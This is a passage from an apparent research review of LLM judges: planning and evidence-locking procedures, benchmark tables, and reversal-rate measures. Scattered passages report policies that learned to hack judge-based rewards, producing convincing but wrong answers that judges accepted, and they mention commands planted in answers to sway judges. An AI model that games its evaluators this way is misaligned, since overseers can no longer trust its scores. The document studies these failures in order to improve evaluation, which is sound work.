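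Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that other judges also accept such errors. Training raised the share of the policy's answers that a judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the policy's accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though the judges had to agree. Agreement among judges is therefore a weak substitute for checking the answers. Zhou suppressed reasoning in both the policy and the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have exposed the errors.

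None of these experiments repeats the March comparison with human ratings. Ratings would be more useful for the first 700 steps, when the reference's scores were rising slowly, than for the refusals, where anyone can see that the essay is missing. If the answers were really improving during those steps, a reasoning judge would work well for training as long as the developer stopped in time. Raters could also compare those answers with the best ones from policies trained with plain judges, before reward hacking set in. They would need to rate whether an answer follows the instruction separately from how good it is otherwise, since people are drawn to polish too.

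## Making the judge fix its criteria before it compares

A judge that decides what matters only after reading both answers can choose criteria that favor the polished one. Two procedures from 2026 try to prevent this. PlanJudge has the judge choose its criteria before it reads the answers, and Proof-Before-Preference has it record its evidence before it gives any scores. The 2023 prompt similarly had GPT-4 write metrics first, but that step added only about a point once the prompt contained clear rules.

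### How PlanJudge works

Huang and colleagues proposed PlanJudge in the same study that found DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ weaker than their plain counterparts on BiasBench. PlanJudge has two steps and needs only prompts, whereas Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner to plan.

1. In the planning step, the judge receives the user's instruction and the type of task, but neither answer. It writes a plan for assessing answers, which may include a reference answer.
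2. In the execution step, the judge receives the instruction, both answers and the plan. It has to follow the plan step by step, use nothing else, explain how it applied the plan, and give a verdict.

For the rivers pair, the judge would first see only "Name three rivers in France. Give only the names." A good plan would have three primary criteria: the answer names exactly three rivers, all of them are in France, and it contains only the names. Readability would be a secondary criterion, for choosing between answers that meet the primary ones. When the judge reads the answers, the one with descriptions fails the third criterion, so the bare list wins. Because the plan lists the constraint and ranks it above readability, the judge is less likely to overlook it or let readability outweigh it.

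Huang and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining the plan. They wrote one plan by hand for each type of task. In the self-written version, the model drafts a new plan for each instruction. The combined version is meant to integrate the two. The published prompts for the self-written and combined versions have identical wording, so the difference presumably lies in the slot for the task type, which may hold the hand-written plan in the combined version. Neither prompt asks the model to separate primary from secondary criteria, though Huang and colleagues credit that separation for the method's success.

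| Test | Judge | No plan | Hand-written | Self-written | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | DeepSeek-V3 | 76.49% | 78.99% | 79.94% | 86.83% |
| LLMBar | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.00% | 79.31% | 80.56% | 86.21% |
| LLMBar | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.71% | 66.77% | 71.16% | 75.55% |
| LLMBar | QwQ-32B | 79.31% | 79.31% | 82.76% | 83.07% |
| BiasBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25% | 92.11% | 81.25% | 98.75% |
| BiasBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00% | 75.00% | 81.25% | 97.50% |
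| BiasBench | Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50% | 87.50% | 75.00% | 93.59% |
| BiasBench | QwQ-32B | 67.50% | 82.50% | 83.75% | 95.00% |

The combined plan helped every judge on both tests. R1 went from 52 to 78 correct verdicts out of 80 on BiasBench, and from 10 to 17 out of 17 on the length pairs.

On LLMBar, all four judges gained more from the combined plan than from the other two plans put together, though QwQ did so by only one pair. R1 gained 1 pair from the hand-written plan, 5 from its own and 23 from the combined one. The combined plan can both set priorities and name the constraint in a particular instruction. A hand-written plan covers a whole type of task, so it can set priorities but can't include a constraint like "only the names". A plan that the model writes for one instruction can include that constraint but may rank it no higher than clarity.

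With self-written plans, R1 and QwQ each gained 13 pairs on BiasBench, V3 gained none, and Qwen2.5 lost 6. Qwen2.5's loss is only about one standard error, so it may be chance, but a self-written plan could do harm if it included separate steps for detail and completeness. The reasoning judges may have written better plans or followed them better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each judge used its own plan, but having Qwen2.5 follow QwQ's plans would.

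### A planned plain judge against a planned reasoning judge

With the combined plan, V3 got 277 of LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs right and R1 got 275. On BiasBench, V3 got 79 of 80 right and R1 got 78. R1's training to reason no longer gave it any advantage on these tests, though without a plan it had led V3 by only 8 pairs on LLMBar.

With a plan, Qwen2.5 got 241 LLMBar pairs right and QwQ got 265. This gap of 24 pairs is smaller than the 37 without a plan, but it is still more than two standard errors. On BiasBench the two models ended up close together. The smaller models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* behaved more like the Qwen models, since a rubric closed only about half of the 4B model's gap on Chat Hard. A plan seems able to replace much of the benefit of reasoning training in a strong plain model, and less of it in a weaker one. A plain judge given a plan still does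 some reasoning, because it has to explain how it applied each step.

The gains on LLMBar were uneven across the four subsets. These are the numbers of correct verdicts without a plan and with the combined plan.

| Subset | Pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | 102 → 114 | 94 → 119 | 85 → 97 | 94 → 108 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 74 → 87 | 83 → 80 | 67 → 74 | 79 → 83 |
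| GPTOut | 47 | 39 → 35 | 38 → 37 | 34 → 32 | 42 → 35 |
| Manual | 46 | 29 → 41 | 37 → 39 | 30 → 38 | 38 → 39 |

The counts are based on the assumption that Huang and colleagues accidentally swapped Manual and Neighbor in the rows for the planned judges. V3's published "Manual" score of 85.07% matches 114 of Neighbor's 134 items, but no whole number of Manual's 46.

All four judges improved on Neighbor, where the losing answer addresses a different instruction. That mismatch should be easy to spot with a plan that describes the requested task. All four got worse on GPTOut, by 14 verdicts in total. GPT-4 also got worse there in 2023 when it wrote metrics and a reference answer first. Both declines may have happened because the better answer on GPTOut sometimes takes an unexpected form.

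### Do the hand-written plans give the answer away?

The gains would mean less if the hand-written plans warned the judge about the biases being tested. Huang and colleagues print their plans for RewardBench but not for BiasBench or LLMBar, so readers can't check. The prompt for the execution step does include a warning about one of BiasBench's six biases, telling the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. A single warning like this can have a large effect without any plan, as the one about majority opinion did in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*.

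The RewardBench plans are also suspect because they describe what the winning and losing answers in each category tend to look like. In the ordinary chat plan, the better answer is comprehensive and detailed, and the worse one is "typically brief". In the Chat Hard plan, the worse answer may misread the instruction, add irrelevant information or fail to meet specific requirements. Someone who knows how a benchmark was built can write such a description, but a developer judging new answers doesn't know in advance what the worse one will look like.

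On the rivers pair, the judge would probably pick the descriptions under the chat plan, for their detail, and the bare list under the Chat Hard plan, because the descriptions break a specific requirement. "Name three rivers in France" looks like ordinary chat, so a program that sorts requests by type could easily give the judge the wrong plan.

The Chat Hard results also suggest that a plan's wording matters a lot. Chat Hard includes all 319 of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, yet the combined plan changed the four judges' scores by only −0.5 to +1.9 points. One reason is that some judges already did better on these pairs before the plan was added, under RewardBench's own prompt. But the scores with a plan are also hard to reconcile with those on LLMBar. With a plan, R1 got about 370 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right. If it got 275 of the adversarial pairs right, as it did on LLMBar, it got only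 95 of the other 137 right, or 69%. That seems low, since most of the other pairs come from LLMBar's Natural set, on which GPT-4 scored about 95% in 2023. The plan for Chat Hard probably helped less on the adversarial pairs than the plan for LLMBar did.

The study also lacks a control for the order of the steps. The planned judges differ from the unplanned ones in their criteria, in the warning about length and sometimes in having a reference answer. One could test whether it matters that the criteria come first by having a judge write its plan with both answers in view and comparing the results.

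### Whether judges do what the developer tells them

A plan helps only if the judge follows it. Huang and colleagues measured something close to this with pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept pairs in which answer A was better overall but answer B was better on one of the five qualities. The judge compared each pair twice, first overall and then on that quality alone, with instructions to ignore everything else.

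The reversal rate is the share of initial preferences for A that the judge reverses when it has to consider only the named quality:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(A_i \succ B_i \mid \text{overall}) \cdot \mathbb{1}(B_i \succ A_i \mid \text{one quality})}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(A_i \succ B_i \mid \text{overall})}$$

Here 𝟙 equals 1 when the judge has the stated preference and 0 otherwise. If the judge prefers A overall in eight of ten pairs, then switches to B in six of those eight when told to consider only helpfulness, its reversal rate is 6/8, or 75%. The two pairs in which it preferred B from the start don't count.

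Reasoning judges had the higher rate in all four comparisons.

| Plain judge → reasoning judge | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 87.80% → 95.24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 83.19% → 91.11% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | 95.67% → 97.44% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct → Thinking | 82.50% → 91.18% |

Huang and colleagues report that the reasoning judges repeatedly restated and checked the evaluation instructions as they reasoned. Three of the four also resisted commands planted in the answers better, on average, than their non-reasoning counterparts. The fourth, QwQ, did slightly worse than Qwen2.5.

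The measure has some flaws. A judge's rate covers only the pairs in which it initially preferred A, so two judges being compared are rated on different sets of pairs. The overall labels can also be strange. In the published example, which compares two advertising headlines for a house in Seattle, each overall score is the sum of five ratings. The winner beats the loser 10 to 8, although it scores zero for helpfulness and correctness and gets 4 of its points for verbosity. A judge that switches when told to consider helpfulness may simply be abandoning a doubtful verdict.

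More importantly, the reversal rate measures whether the judge follows the developer's instructions for judging, not whether it detects that an answer breaks the user's instruction. A judge with a perfect rate would choose the bare list when told to consider only the constraints and the descriptions when told to consider only the level of detail.

### Why reasoning models can be obedient judges and disobedient writers

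The reversal rates seem to conflict with studies of reasoning models that write answers rather than judge them. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems along with instructions about the answer. The models that reasoned best often followed these instructions poorly. Training on long reasoning chains, or by reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, often made models worse at following instructions, especially when their outputs were long. Simple interventions partly reversed this decline but reduced accuracy on the problems.

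A model writing an answer has to keep a constraint in mind while solving a problem and producing a long text, and one slip breaks the constraint. When it judges one named quality, it only has to consider that quality and choose between two verdicts. So it might add an unwanted remark to its own list of rivers and still recognize the same fault in someone else's.

*ReasonIF* (2025), by a team from Together AI and Stanford, is a more direct warning for PlanJudge because it tests instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language, format and length. The open models tested, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, each followed the instructions in fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces, and compliance fell further on harder problems. An evaluation plan is also an instruction about how to reason, so a judge might stray from the plan in its trace and then write an explanation that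 appears to follow it. The BiasBench gains show that plans affect verdicts, but not that judges carry out every step. Both studies are from 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

Proof-Before-Preference, which Tapwal and colleagues designed for comparing summaries, fixes the evidence as well as the criteria.

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or cite the passages that support it, and the judge may not yet give a verdict.
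2. The notes are now locked, so the judge can't change them or add to them. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores, normally with equal weights, and names the winner or declares a tie. Its one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with a structured prompt that named the same four criteria but had no lock. The judges were the same five small plain models as in their label experiments, and most of the pairs were again paraphrases by a single model. The ranges cover the five judges.

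| Measure | Structured prompt, no lock | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after the true labels were revealed | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift of verdicts towards a padded summary | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift of verdicts towards a more confident summary | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that matched the padding cue | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Ties in 1,000 comparisons, no labels | 710–840 | 824–937 |
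| Ties in 1,000 comparisons, "true" labels | 76–215 | 825–925 |

In the last two rows, Gemma without the lock declared 840 ties when it saw no labels and only 215 when it did. With the lock, it declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with them.

Ties were mostly the right verdict on these pairs, since two human annotators, given 100 of them, declared ties on 94 and 92. But a judge that always declared a tie would score perfectly on every measure in the table, even though a tie would be an error when only one answer follows the instruction. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how the locked procedure did on pairs with a clear winner, so their results show that the judge resists irrelevant cues, but not that it can still recognize the better answer.

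The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lock either, because the locked procedure also requires quotations and numerical scores, which the structured prompt, as printed, does not. The printed prompt for the locked procedure includes both summaries and their labels along with the scoring instructions. If the judge can still see the summaries and labels when it scores, the lock on the evidence depends entirely on the judge following instructions.

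With the four standard criteria, the procedure could easily fail on the rivers pair. Suppose that the notes led to these scores.

| Criterion | Bare list | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | 5 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 2 |
| Fluency | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The result is a tie because none of the criteria covers "Give only the names". A fifth criterion, adherence to the instruction, could break it. The judge would have to quote an offending phrase, such as "the longest river in the country", before it gave any scores, and a program could check that the phrase occurs in the answer. If the bare list scored 5 on this criterion and the other answer scored 2, the bare list would win by 22 to 19.

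Equal weights still let polish make up for the violation. If the judge had found the short descriptions perfectly concise and given them 5 instead of 2, the totals would be 22 each. The other four criteria can favor the polished answer by at most 4 × 5 = 20 points. Adherence therefore needs a weight above 20 for a one-point lead on it to always decide the verdict, which amounts to a rule that the instruction comes first.

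### When the plan leaves out a constraint

Neither procedure ensures that the judge applies a constraint it left out at the start. If the plan for the rivers pair covers only the number of rivers and their location, both answers pass, and the judge will probably decide on readability or detail. A judge without a plan might have noticed "Give only the names" while comparing the answers. PlanJudge shows the judge the instruction again during the comparison but tells it to stick to the plan, and Proof-Before-Preference forbids new evidence once scoring begins, so the more closely a judge follows these rules, the less likely it is to correct an omission.

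Let *q* be the probability that the plan includes the constraint, *h* the probability that the judge catches a violation of a constraint in the plan, *u* the probability that it catches a violation of one outside it, and *n* the probability that it would catch the violation without any plan. Planning catches more violations when

$$qh + (1-q)u > n.$$

For example, suppose a judge catches 60% of violations when it doesn't plan. When it does, it catches 90% of the violations its plan covers and none of the others. Planning then helps only if the plan includes the violated constraint more than two-thirds of the time. If a two-sentence instruction contains one short rule, the plan will usually include it. Omissions are more likely when a long instruction contains a dozen rules, but neither study measured how often they occur.

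Letting the judge add criteria after reading the answers would help it catch some constraints it had missed, but it could then also add "gives useful context" because the descriptions in an answer do that. A compromise would be to allow an addition only if the judge can quote the words in the user's instruction that require it. The judge could then still add "Give only the names" late, but it couldn't add a criterion for context because nothing in the rivers instruction asks for it.

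A complete plan can also fail if the answer persuades the judge that a criterion doesn't apply. In the March 2026 training experiment, a plain judge had a rubric for every instruction, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Huang and colleagues and Tapwal and colleagues tested their procedures only on fixed sets of answers, none of which came from a model trained to get past them.
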